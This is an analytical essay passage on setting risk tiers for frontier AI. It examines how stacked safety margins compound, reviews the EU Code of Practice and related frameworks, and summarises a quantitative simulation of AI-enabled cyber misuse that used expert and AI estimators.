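Assessors can enter high values for inputs such as the number of attackers, or rate the system at a high percentile of the estimated risk. Whoever sets the tier boundary can also place it below the level of risk society tolerates. Each of these choices can be reasonable alone, but different people may make them without knowing how much caution the others have added.

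Suppose society tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. To be safe, a regulator sets the boundary ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000. The developer's assessors, also to be safe, rate each system at the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution with a geometric standard deviation of 3. That percentile is 3.3 times the mean, so a system passes only if its mean risk is about 33 times below the tolerated level. If the assessors instead enter the 95th percentile for each of three equally uncertain inputs, their result is 12.5 times the mean, and the total margin is a factor of 125.

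For a system that only just passes, these choices have the following effects. The last column gives the chance, on the assessors' own distribution, that the true risk is above the tolerated level:

| Where the caution is | Mean risk per year | Chance of exceeding the tolerated level |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 in 10,000 | 29% |
| Rating | 1 in 33,000 | 5% |
| Boundary | 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% |
| Rating and boundary | 1 in 330,000 | 0.01% |
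| Every input, and boundary | 1 in 1,250,000 | Under 0.0001% |

With the lower boundary, a borderline system's chance of exceeding the tolerated level is about 500 times smaller than the 5% a manager may infer from "95th percentile" on the assessment. The developer would have to restrict or withhold every system with a mean risk between 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 10,000, although society tolerates that much risk.

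Greater uncertainty can shrink the combined margin. With a geometric standard deviation of 27, the 95th percentile is no higher than the mean, so a system's risk only needs to be ten times lower than the tolerated level.

Caputo and colleagues propose "safety buffers" so that borderline systems do not end up in too low a tier. They would match each buffer to the likely measurement error and make the buffers larger in higher tiers, where mistakes do more harm. Assessors should allow for measurement error in the rating, because it varies from one system to another, and for the greater harm in the tier boundary. Allowing for measurement error in the boundary would be open to Finkel's objection to uniform margins.

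The boundary can reflect how much society dreads a harm, because that dread does not depend on which system causes the harm. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter, in line with the square rule that Nichols and Zeckhauser doubted.

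Koessler and colleagues also put a "margin of safety" in the risk threshold, and would make it larger for more serious and irreversible harms. They expect risk thresholds to tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. This is a practical reason to put the margin in the threshold, because a company that understates its own percentiles still can't change a threshold that a regulator has set. They also suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

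Two margins may cover different uncertainties, so using both is not always double counting. Assessors can be unsure both how capable a model is and how much harm a given capability would cause. But separate 95th percentiles would still compound, as they do for other multiplied inputs. It is better to enter realistic inputs, combine the uncertainties, and apply any caution about them once, to the final distribution. Assessors can then set the boundary according to how bad the harm would be.

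### Margins in proposals and rules

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, written for a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) ask for caution in several places. But they say that a developer may compare a threshold with either the mean estimate of uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they say the developer should do a larger study.

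They also want the thresholds themselves set at "highly conservative levels". For models that anyone can download, they suggest a limit on weapons-related ability about halfway to a human expert's. More generally, they would draw the line where the increase in risk is "substantial", before it becomes "severe". They add that some thresholds should be set as if the model had no safeguards, because users can get around nearly all safeguards.

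Each recommendation addresses a weakness, but combining them makes the total margin hard to work out. In the biological example, ignoring the safeguards would lower the second boundary from 6 to 1.5. A developer that also used the upper end of the interval and stopped halfway to the dangerous level would not know how cautious it was overall.

Raman and colleagues are more convincing when they warn about the baseline. If developers judge each new model by how much risk it adds to that of models already available, total risk could grow exponentially, especially with downloadable models, which nobody can withdraw. For example, if each release is allowed to add 20% to the risk from the one before, ten releases that each add the full 20% will multiply the risk about sixfold while staying within the limit.

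The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to set their own risk tiers, justify them, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state the "underlying assumptions and uncertainties". The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists do not yet have the data to assess fully. It is voluntary, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it may shape expectations for AI developers worldwide.

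The Code also calls for a safety margin. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer setting the margin must consider gaps in its earlier tests and the risk that safeguards could fail. If the developer had already raised its estimate of a model's abilities to allow for what the tests missed, it would be counting the same uncertainty twice. A template framework from METR (2025), based mainly on the Code, has one section on accepting risks and another on how well safeguards work. Someone filling it in could easily allow for safeguard failure in both.

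The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the Code with the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in November 2025. It summarises the Code as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have built much of their caution into the rating, by treating a model as over a threshold when they cannot rule out that it is. But in 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Without such limits, nobody can calculate a company's safety margin.

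### A simulation of cyber misuse

A tier based on expected harm needs an estimate of that harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made one of the first systematic attempts to produce one. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and calculated the damage from each as:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

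An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the chance of success is itself a product of several probabilities. The team first estimated these quantities for attackers without useful AI, mostly from published data on past attacks. It then asked how the estimates would change if attackers had an AI that could solve increasingly hard tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability.

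Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for ransomware attacks on small companies. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their reasons at an online workshop and then revised their answers. This scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five experts with different backgrounds.

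The team fitted a distribution to each answer and ran a simulation. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every input from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values together. Drawing all the values from one expert preserved any link between that expert's errors. Pooling the answers separately for each input would have lost that link and probably understated the spread of the results.

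In almost every scenario, the spread of the estimated damage widened as AI capability increased. The human experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement grew as the test tasks became harder. Their distribution for total damage was so skewed that the mean lay above the 75th percentile. If the distribution was roughly lognormal, the mean was at least 2.5 times the median, so a tier based on the median would have understated the expected harm.

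The AI estimators also answered the ransomware questions. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. Their estimates of the increase in total risk could differ from the experts' by more than a factor of ten. The human experts' tails grew heavier as capability increased, while the AI estimators' tails showed no clear pattern.

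In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the calculated risk fell when attackers used the best AI of the time. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The AI estimators thought that imperfect tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower a mean even when the best guess rises. For quantities, the study used a distribution with this mean:

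mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 0 to 200, with a mean of 40. An estimator then judges that AI raises the most likely number to 12, with a range of 8 to 16. The mean drops to 12, so AI appears to remove most of the risk.

### Can the result set a tier?

The simulation estimates expected damage in dollars a year, which a regulator could compare with the boundary of a mean-based tier set in the same unit. The regulator could also use the distribution to see how much caution a given percentile adds. But Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the mean depends heavily on the extreme values that their method captures least well.

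They asked experts for a range around each input and, although they expect damage per attack to have a long tail, did not model rare catastrophes separately. Suppose the model gives a mean of $100 million a year but leaves out a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an attack that does $500 billion of damage. Including that attack would raise the mean sixfold, to $600 million a year, yet the experts' ranges might look just as reasonable without it.

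The study also assumes that attackers can use all of an AI's abilities and that defenders do not improve, which both tend to raise the estimate. But it covers only nine kinds of attack, so the total risk could be higher. The method works poorly for attacks that do not happen today. If no amateurs currently attack uranium processing plants, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero, so someone would have to guess the number directly.

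Estimating damage from test scores also requires judgement, because no data connect the two. Estimates can differ by a factor of ten depending on who makes them, and each tier is a factor of ten wide, so the choice of estimators can decide the tier. Tests with real users would give firmer evidence about current models, but they cannot measure future models, and nobody could run a realistic trial of state espionage.

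Murray and colleagues think their results are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. Koessler and colleagues also suggest a cautious way to use risk estimates in decisions. An estimate above the boundary could oblige a company to inform its board or regulator, or to run more thorough tests, rather than automatically blocking a release. A company could calculate the mean once with human experts and once with AI estimators, and bring in outside testers if only one result was above the boundary.
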